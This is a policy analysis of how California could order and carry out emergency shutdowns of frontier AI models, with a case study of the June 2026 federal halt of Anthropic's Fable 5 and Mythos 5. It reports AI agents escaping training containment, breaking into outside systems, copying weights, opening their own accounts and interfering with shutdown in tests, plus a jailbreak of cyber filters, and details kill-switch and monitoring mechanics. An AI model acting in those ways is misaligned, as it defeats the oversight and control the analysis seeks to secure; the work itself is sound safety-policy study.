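The most important missing detail is a deadline. A bill could require the state to file its evidence within 24 hours and the court to hear the company within 48 hours of its request. It should also say what happens if the court is late. If the order lapsed automatically, a company could restart a dangerous model just because the court was busy. Sending the case to another judge at once would be safer.

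The court would also need a standard of proof. "More likely than not" is too strict for predicting a catastrophe, but it would suit facts about the past. The state could be required to prove that the agents probably copied the weights, and then to show only a credible risk that the copying would lead to disaster. The company could win by showing that officials had misread the logs, and the state would not have to predict the future with any precision.

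Some of the evidence will be too dangerous to publish, such as a transcript of a chatbot explaining how to grow a virus, and a whistleblower may need protection from the employer. Still, the company can't answer evidence it has never seen. After the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond. California could let a few of the company's lawyers and engineers read sensitive material under a court order not to disclose it. If the state wanted to withhold something even from them, the judge should have to decide whether a summary would be enough.

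Finally, the order needs an end date. Emergency protective orders in domestic violence cases last at most seven days, and under the strip-mining law in *Hodel*, a halt expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing near the mine. The Cal OES director might be allowed to halt a model for two days and the governor to extend the order to ten, with a court's approval required for anything longer. Each extension should require evidence that the danger still exists, including whatever officials have learned since the shutdown. If the company has repaired the fault and an IVO has confirmed the repair, the state should have to let the model restart.

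## How a model in use would be shut down

To obey a shutdown order, a company has to find and stop every copy of the model that it controls. A popular model may have thousands of copies in several companies' data centers.

### What the company has to stop

One copy of a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. If each AI chip holds 192 gigabytes, at least six chips have to share each copy. Engineers call the use of a trained model "inference" and the program that runs a copy an "inference engine." A company runs many of these engines side by side.

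People use a model through its developer's app or website, and other businesses connect their software to it through a programming interface. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models and may run copies in their own data centers.

An agent uses the same engines but sends one request after another. An ordinary program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, then sends back the result with a request for the next one. That program may run on a customer's computers, where the developer can't see it.

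Stopping the model doesn't stop everything an agent has started. If the developer refuses the agent's next request, the agent gets no further instructions. But if the agent has already installed a program that copies files every night, that program will keep running.

The quickest way to stop a model is usually to refuse new requests and cut off the answers in progress. This leaves the weights in memory, so the company can easily restart the model. Removing the weights from the chips takes longer to reverse, and switching off the servers affects everything else that runs on them.

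### The four levels of a risk containment protocol

GovOps's risk containment protocol has four levels: computing power, agents, internal access and deployment. Each would stop different things. The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

| Level | What stops | Who can stop it | Speed | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Servers that train or run the model | Developer or data center owner | Minutes | Copies in other data centers |
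| Agents | Long tasks that the model is directing | Developer or customer | Seconds to minutes | Programs the agents have already started |
| Internal access | Use by the company's own staff and research systems | Developer | Seconds to minutes | The public service |
| Deployment | Apps, programming interfaces and cloud sales | Developer and cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Internal use |

Shutting off computing power is the crudest of these methods, but it works even if the software controls have failed. It can also stop a training run at little cost, because companies regularly save their progress. If a run costs $100,000 an hour and the company saves it every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most $100,000 of work. Other users of the same machines usually lose more.

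At the agent level, the company could halt the long tasks and still let people ask the model questions. That would suit a model that gives harmless answers but misbehaves when it can act on its own for hours. The company could also revoke the agents' credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let them into other systems. Revoking them works even if an agent's model has moved to a server the company doesn't control, because the agent still needs a key to enter those systems. It works less well if the agent has stolen other keys or opened accounts of its own, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI test.

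Internal access matters because companies use their newest models before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the same day as the GovOps report, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document. An order that covered only the public service would leave the model with all of that access.

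OpenAI has already paused access to a model that was in use. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks, and paused their access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

Halting internal use doesn't reduce a company's sales, but it can interfere with monitoring. Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, so an order to stop every model at once could shut down the one tracking the escaped agents. A protocol should specify which models do the monitoring and whether they can run separately from the suspected model.

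A company has the most options when a model is deployed. It could withdraw the model completely, remove the model's ability to run programs, or restrict certain users. OpenAI already reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for people it has vetted, through a program for cyber defenders called Daybreak and one for life scientists called Rosalind. If a chatbot started teaching people how to grow viruses, its developer could block biology questions from the public but let approved vaccine researchers continue. The developer would be relying on its vetting, though, and a thief could use an approved researcher's account.

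### What OpenAI can do now

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed.

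OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers to internet access. It did not have to take ChatGPT offline, because the pause covered only training and evaluation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach, and that the improvements it made then had not been enough.

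In November OpenAI described a better shutdown system in *Control Room*. A central system now tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a person or an automated monitor first marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The engines briefly store recent permissions to reduce their workload, which causes the delay. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

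A state could reasonably look for two strengths of this design in any company's protocol. The check happens in the engine, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the agent's program forgot to include a stop button. And if Control Room breaks or somebody tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests from frontier research jobs until it is working again.

The speed of a shutdown matters a great deal when many agents are running. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. If each agent acted once every ten seconds, a group that size would take about 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and nine million in two and a half hours.

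But the 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to stop the job. On 20 September, a perfect switch would have saved most of the two and a half hours, but not the time OpenAI needed to notice the problem and start investigating. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is a good rule, because a confused or absent employee can't keep a suspicious job running by doing nothing. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors, so a company that spent $1 billion on running models would spend about $200 million more on monitoring them.

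The 35-second figure applies to research jobs. OpenAI says it runs its customers' models on a more centralized system and can already take them offline, 凤凰网 reports, but that statement doesn't include a measured time. Copying the research design directly might also be a mistake, because an outage would do much more harm in an emergency room than in a research laboratory. If a switch for ChatGPT worked 99.9 percent of the time and every failure stopped the service, users would lose almost nine hours of service a year.

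Models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests, so the switch and the people operating it should not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Carrying out one order

Suppose a developer serves a model from its own data centers and through two cloud companies, and that thousands of customers use it in their agents. At 2 p.m. the Cal OES director orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere. With some preparation, the afternoon might go like this:

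| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | Cal OES telephones the order to the developer |
| 2:05 p.m. | The developer confirms that the order is real and blocks requests to its own service |
| 2:06 p.m. | The last answers on the developer's servers stop |
| 2:10 p.m. | The developer uses a remote switch to stop the model at the first cloud company |
| 3:15 p.m. | Staff at the second cloud company finish removing the model by hand |
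| Next day | Customers are still checking what their agents left running |

The company spends the first five minutes checking that the call is genuine. A criminal who impersonated Cal OES could take a company's main product offline, or demand money not to. The state and the company should agree beforehand on telephone numbers, codes and the names of people who can confirm an order at any hour.

Blocking the model on the developer's own servers is relatively easy, but the developer has to know which versions count as "the model". It may have a faster version, a version for programmers and several customized for large clients. If the app automatically switches to one of these, users may keep using a model similar to the dangerous one. SB 1047's full-shutdown duty would have covered derivatives that the developer controlled. A new order could also cover them, or it could name the versions that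 may stay on. An older model might be a safe substitute if it can't do what prompted the shutdown.

The second cloud company takes an hour longer because it runs its own copies of the model, which the developer can't switch off remotely. Its staff have to find the copies, check the contract and work out which customers have reserved servers. A developer could avoid most of this by requiring a remote switch in its contract. Without one, an order that names only the developer might leave the cloud company unsure whether it has to obey, so the statute should let the state name both.

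The customers' agents stop receiving instructions as soon as their next requests fail. Some customers, though, will have set up their agents to switch to a rival's model when the first one stops responding. The rival's model would then take over the half-finished task, with the first model's notes and passwords. That is what the customer wants when the task is sorting invoices, but if the first model had been planning an attack and had written the plan into its notes, the second might continue it.

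The developer can't log in to its customers' computers to check. It can tell them that an emergency has occurred and which agents used the model, and ask them to cancel those agents' credentials and look for programs that are still running. A small shop that bought its agent from a software vendor might not know how to do this, or even which model the agent used. The developer would have to warn the vendors too.

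The state also needs to check that the model is off. It can check the public service by sending requests through the app and both cloud companies. Internal use is harder to observe from outside. A data center's electricity use would fall if its chips went idle, but it might not fall if the developer used them to run a different model. An on-site IVO could check much more directly by looking at which weights the engines have loaded.

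### Testing and certifying the switch

GovOps would have each company's protocol tested by an IVO and certified by a senior company official. The September escape is a good argument for the test. OpenAI's kill switch failed even though the company had more reason than almost anyone to make sure it could stop its models, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Shutting down the whole service for a drill would be disruptive, so an IVO could instead start with 1 percent of the servers, time how long the last copy of the model takes to stop, and repeat the exercise with the control system broken. It should also phone the cloud companies at 3 a.m. without warning, because an unanswered call could prevent a shutdown just as faulty software could.

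Small drills can miss problems that appear only at full scale. OpenAI describes an outage in which a safeguard had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all took effect at once and knocked out several inference engines. Each part could have passed a test on its own, so an IVO should also study past outages and occasionally run a larger drill, perhaps late on a Sunday night, after notifying hospitals.

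Certification addresses a different weakness. Nobody at a large company may feel responsible for the shutdown switch. Since 2002, federal law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An executive who has to certify a shutdown switch will probably ask the engineers harder questions. But the executive can't inspect thousands of servers and may, in good faith, certify a switch that doesn't work. The certificate would be better evidence if it had to include the latest test results, with the time each level took and whatever went wrong.

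Companies will need time to prepare for shutdown orders. Newsom wants the Legislature to act on AI safety bills within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A company could write a shutdown protocol in a month, but renegotiating contracts with cloud companies and building remote switches may take longer. The Legislature could require the simplest measures at once, such as an emergency telephone line and a way to block the company's own service, and set a later deadline for the rest.

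### Internet and electricity providers

GovOps also gives internet and electricity providers a role in containment. They could help if a developer refuses to act or has lost control of its systems, though less than one might expect.

An electricity company can cut off a data center in moments, but the servers may keep running. Large data centers have batteries and usually diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more, so someone on site would have to shut off the backup power too. The cut would also affect every other business in the building, which might include a hospital that keeps its patient records there. A sudden loss of power can destroy recent logs, which engineers may need to find out whether the agents had finished copying the weights.

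Cutting the internet connection is often the better choice. The model keeps running, but it can't send its weights out or attack anyone outside, and the logs survive. But a large data center usually has connections from several providers, and cutting all but one may achieve nothing. The developer, the building's owner and the providers would need a list of the connections before an emergency. The developer would also need some other way to reach its own machines, because cutting the connection would otherwise lock it out along with the agents.

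A protocol could put these steps last, for use when the software controls have failed. The providers would need a quick way to confirm an order, and they would need legal protection if they obeyed a mistaken one. Without that protection, an electricity company might delay the shutdown while its lawyers assessed its liability.

### Copies beyond the company's reach

Open-weight models are the clearest example of models that nobody can fully shut down. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

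Suppose California decided that Kimi K3.1 Pro posed an imminent threat. It might persuade or order websites to remove the download, and cloud companies to stop selling access to the model. That could reduce its use considerably, because most people don't own the expensive chips that a large model needs. But anyone who had the chips and had already downloaded the weights could keep running the model, including attackers, who would be the least likely to delete it.

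Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. A shutdown order can fully work on an open-weight model only before it is published, so the state would have to know about the danger by then.

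Stolen weights raise a similar problem, except that the developer may not know who has them. Nothing in a file of numbers lets the developer switch it off from afar. The best chance is to interrupt the theft, and how long that chance lasts depends on the speed of the connection. Copying the 1,000-gigabyte model from earlier would take:

- 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed inside the industry;
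- a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second;
- about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, roughly a household connection.

With an on-site verifier, the state might have its evidence 18 hours after the first alarm. An order at that point would come far too late to stop a theft at the first two speeds, but could come just in time at the third. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit may do more good than a kill switch, because it slows a theft before anyone has noticed it. Thieves could respond by copying slowly over several weeks or by removing a disk, so the limit needs to be combined with monitoring.

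If thieves get a complete copy of a model, shutting down the developer's service won't stop the stolen copy. It would only cut off honest customers, unless the two copies were working together or the service was helping the thieves in some other way. The state would do better to look for the machines running the stolen copy and ask their owners to switch them off. A frontier model needs enough chips that a cloud company might notice it, especially if the developer can describe what the weights look like on a disk.

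Copies abroad are easier to shut down, at least technically, if the developer runs them, because the same software can block a model in Oregon, Ireland and Japan within a minute. Shutdown is harder if a foreign partner holds the weights and runs the model under its own country's law. The partner might want to hear from its own government before disconnecting a local hospital. It is a separate legal question whether California may give an order with effects so far away.

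### Hospitals and utilities that depend on the model

A sudden shutdown can endanger people who have nothing to do with the threat. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patients' records, check prescriptions and draft instructions for people going home. If the model stops, doctors can still do this work, but more slowly, and a tired doctor may miss a dangerous combination of drugs that the model would have caught. The danger would be greater at a hospital that had cut staff because it relied on the model.

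At a utility, shutting down an agent that is halfway through changing the settings on a set of pumps could leave some of them on the new settings and others on the old. Engineers who design industrial machinery usually plan for interruptions by choosing a safe state for the equipment, such as having a valve close when it loses power. Similarly, if an agent stops responding, the ordinary software around it should hold the pumps at safe settings and alert a human operator.

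One option is to give customers 15 minutes' notice so that their agents can finish their work or hand it to people. That makes sense when the danger is a chatbot's answers about biology, but not when the danger is the agents, which could use the time to cause harm. The state could also let a short list of hospitals keep using the model for a day or two, with its internet access and ability to run programs turned off.

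Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second company's model ready. This works well if one hospital does it, but everyone's backup could fail if all the halted model's customers switched at once. If that model had been doing 30 percent of the industry's work, its rivals' load would rise from 70 to 100 units, an increase of 43 percent, and they might not have enough spare chips. Rivals could decide in advance to serve hospitals and utilities first and make less urgent requests wait.

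Hospitals and utilities should also practice working without AI, for the same reason they test their generators. A model can become unavailable because of a shutdown order, an ordinary outage or a developer's bankruptcy, and nurses would need the same paper forms in each case. GovOps's protocol would apply to AI companies, so lawmakers would need to add a separate provision to a bill to require customers to practice.

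### When to stop only part of a model

A partial restriction is usually better when officials know which feature, users or machines are causing the danger and can check that the restriction works. In the Hugging Face breach, stopping one internal test and cutting off its agents' network access would have been enough. If a criminal used a public model to attack water utilities, the company could close the criminal's accounts, then watch for new accounts that behave similarly.

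A full shutdown is better when nobody knows how the agents got out, when they may have spread to other parts of the company, or when a narrower measure has already failed. If an official can't tell which of a company's 10,000 agents are taking part in an attack, the official should order all of them stopped rather than try to identify the attackers first.

The earlier comparison of costs can be extended to this choice. Say that a partial restriction would cost $5 million and remove 90 percent of the danger. A full stop for a day would cost $185 million, about what Anthropic takes in each day, and remove all of it. The full stop costs $180 million more and prevents only the last tenth of the expected harm. With *p* and *H* again standing for the probability and cost of the disaster, the extra expense is worthwhile when

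0.1 × *p* × *H* > $180 million, or equivalently *p* × *H* > $1.8 billion.

A $1 billion disaster wouldn't justify the full stop even if it were certain. A $10 billion disaster would justify it only if the probability exceeded 18 percent, and a $100 billion epidemic only if the probability exceeded 1.8 percent. These thresholds depend heavily on the 90 percent figure for the third filter, which officials would be guessing in an emergency. If two filters had just failed, officials should assume a much lower figure for the third, which would make a full stop more attractive.

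Officials can also use a full and a partial shutdown in sequence. If they know very little at 2 p.m., they might stop everything, learn by evening that only the agents are dangerous, and let ordinary chat resume. Users would lose a few hours of service, but starting with a partial shutdown risks leaving the agents running during that time.

### Turning the model back on

Before restarting anything, the company should save the logs, the agents' notes and a copy of the exact weights that were running. Engineers under pressure to restore service may be tempted to wipe the machines and start over, which would remove the traces of an attack and the best evidence of what caused it.

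The company then has to find and repair the fault. When OpenAI paused its long-running model after it misbehaved in internal use, the company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. It restored access only after these changes, and only to a limited group. During its September pause, OpenAI took 11 days to find the cause and add two barriers. A two-day emergency order might therefore expire long before a serious repair was finished, and the state would need an extension from the governor or a court.

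The company's opinion that it has fixed the problem is useful but not sufficient. OpenAI presumably thought its systems were secure enough when it resumed work after the Hugging Face breach, and another agent got out within weeks. An IVO should rerun the test that first revealed the danger and then try variations on it, since a company can easily block one route and leave a similar one open.

Restarting in stages is safer than restoring everything at once. The company might open the model to a few employees for a day, then to 1 percent of customers, then to 10 percent, and stop again if the old behavior returned. After a long halt, customers' software may have millions of requests waiting, and a staged restart also keeps them from all arriving in the same minute, which can overwhelm the engines. The outage that OpenAI described lasted only about 30 minutes and still disrupted many of its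 models. Hospitals could be among the first customers restored, provided the repair had passed its tests.

Agents should probably come back online last, because they can do the most damage without anyone watching. They should also start their tasks over, because an agent that opened its old notes might find the plan that led to the shutdown and continue it. Customers would lose some work, and a person would have to review the notes before recovering anything valuable.

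## The federal halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The closest precedent for a shutdown order came from the federal government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it got a license. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

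Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic released both on 9 June, three days before the order.

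### What officials feared

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters. Amazon told Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

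Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help. Officials worried that the jailbreak would give this ability to anyone with a Fable account. They may also have worried about China. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

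David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable. But Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded.

Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. The jailbreak looks minor on the public evidence. Officials may have had undisclosed intelligence about Chinese access, which would make their alarm easier to understand.

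### Ninety minutes' notice

Axios reconstructed the events from sources on both sides, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time the letter arrived.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening, 11 June | Amazon calls officials about the jailbreak |
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable |
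| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |

Herrera and Nolan's source at Anthropic said the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable as a national security threat. A White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* said officials had been "begging them for hours". Both accounts could be partly true if the officials argued all morning but made no threat until 1 p.m. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection.

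Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused. During the weeks of talks that followed, Anthropic built a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. In 90 minutes, the company could have done little except pull the models or impose a cruder safeguard, such as sending every cybersecurity question to an older model.

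### Export law as an off switch

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

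The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security immediately impose a license requirement on a single company without writing a public rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

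The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

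Neither provision probably covers people who use a model over the internet, because they send questions and get answers but never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

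Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules about releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

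Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". If a model's answer helps someone build a cyberweapon, the answer itself might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

The order's worldwide reach is even harder to defend, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously apply to an accountant in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but says there was no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreigner. Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

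### Why everyone lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic turned them off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and even an American business customer might have had a foreign engineer.

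This result was broader than the letter but matched what officials had asked for by telephone that afternoon. Export law gave them power only over foreigners, but they used it in a way they could expect to affect everyone. It was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, obeying the order would have left much of the problem in place.

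### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no company knows how to build such safeguards.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

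Besides promising a better filter, Anthropic had to agree to search for weaknesses in its own security, tell the government about malicious use and coordinate later releases with officials, according to an installment of *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe. Some of these commitments are sensible precautions, but coordinating future launches has little to do with one jailbreak. An official who can keep a company's best product offline is in a strong position to ask for unrelated concessions. A California statute could prevent this by requiring that the conditions for a restart address only the danger that justified the order.

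The repair was also narrow. The new filter could not have prevented the attacks by Mythos 5 that AISI found four weeks after Fable returned, because AISI was testing the model without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Federal officials had checked whether users could misuse the model, which is separate from whether it would misbehave on its own.

### What customers and allies lost

Most customers probably lost little they depended on, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

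People who defend computer systems had more reason to complain. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. An earlier installment of Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes them as arguing that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it.

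Allied governments had wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Losing access to it held back their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate. Hendrix reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that the order also made foreign officials wonder whether to rely on American AI at all. Those doubts may outlast the order, because a government that has lost access to one model overnight has a reason to buy the next one elsewhere.

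### A lawsuit that came from a customer

Legion LegalTech, a startup that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any judge ruled on them.

Legion would have faced an obstacle that California companies would not. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. Challengers can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but they have much less room to argue that a decision was unreasonable.

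Anthropic negotiated, although it had already shown it was willing to sue the government by fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a deal probably looked faster than a lawsuit.

### Was the order justified?

Officials believed that a dangerous product was on the market and that its maker would not withdraw it. No statute specified how to respond. Sacks said they acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. If they had been right about the danger, a temporary halt would have done little harm by comparison.

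That is a reasonable defense of acting quickly, but not of sending a letter with no reasons and no end date. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also denied the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said other Commerce staff handle such assessments.

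Most outside assessments criticize the lack of a process more than the idea of a halt. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says the United States has no clear, public procedure for restricting a private company's model. It calls for Congress to create one by law, because a later president could easily undo an executive measure. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, written for Just Security the day after the order, Hendrix (2026) calls for regulation that would give everyone involved "a more stable equilibrium". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saw the episode as support for licensing models, according to TechDefused's *The White House just proved Anthropic's own argument*.

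Anthropic, too, says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company objected to how officials used the power.

The order also changed how other companies behaved. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers, reportedly at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI received no order that it could challenge, and officials did not have to write down evidence to justify one.

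### How California's version would differ

California might not have been able to halt Fable. Officials feared that human hackers would use the model, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. Legislators should decide whether the definition should cover them.

Amazon's report would also have been credible evidence that the jailbreak worked, but weak evidence that a catastrophe was imminent. A halt would have achieved little if other models could do the same thing. Suppose a halt costs $100 million, the feared disaster would cost $1 billion, and stopping one model removes 5 percent of the danger because attackers can switch to a rival. The halt then prevents at most $50 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth ordering even if the disaster is otherwise certain. Before halting a model because of a jailbreak, officials should have someone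 try the same task on competing models.

**Decision-maker.** Lutnick signed the federal order, but Bessent, the White House cyber director and several other officials took part in the talks, so it is hard to tell who decided and on what evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence the department had required, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. A California bill could settle these questions in advance.

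Naming one official would not remove political motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic, while Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with the earlier dispute. A governor could also act out of dislike for a company, but written reasons would at least let a judge test the justification for an order.

Anthropic's choice to negotiate suggests that companies may often not ask a court to suspend a shutdown order, particularly if they will need the same officials' goodwill later. A rule requiring the state to file its evidence in court after every order would involve a judge even when the company preferred a private deal.

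**Execution.** Users lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived. That includes any time Anthropic spent reading the letter and arguing with officials, so the technical work may have taken only minutes. Five hours is fast enough for a jailbreak that nobody is known to have used in an attack, but much too slow for escaped agents. If 10,000 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take nearly 17 million actions between the letter's arrival and 10 p.m.

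The halt was also easy to carry out because Anthropic controlled the weights and complied, and neither model resisted. It therefore didn't test how a shutdown would go if the company refused, if agents had copied themselves elsewhere, or if hospitals had built their work around the model for a year.

Anthropic also had strong reasons to obey that California could not give it. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to every country and seek criminal penalties against a company anywhere in the United States. California cannot control exports, so it would have to stop a dangerous model under its own authority to protect public safety.

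## Whether one state can halt a model used everywhere

About one in nine Americans lives in California, but most companies that build frontier models are headquartered there. If the Cal OES director ordered Anthropic to shut down a model, people in Ohio and Japan could lose it too, and they can't vote for the governor who appoints the director. The Governor of California's release describes "an immediate shutdown" without naming a territory, so a bill would have to specify where an order applies.

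### How far an order could reach

| Where the model must stop | What keeps running | Defense in court |
|---|---|---|
| Service to users in California | Everything used from other states and countries | Easiest |
| Operations inside California | Servers elsewhere, which can take over the work | Fairly easy |
| Everywhere the company controls it | Copies outside the company's control | Hardest |

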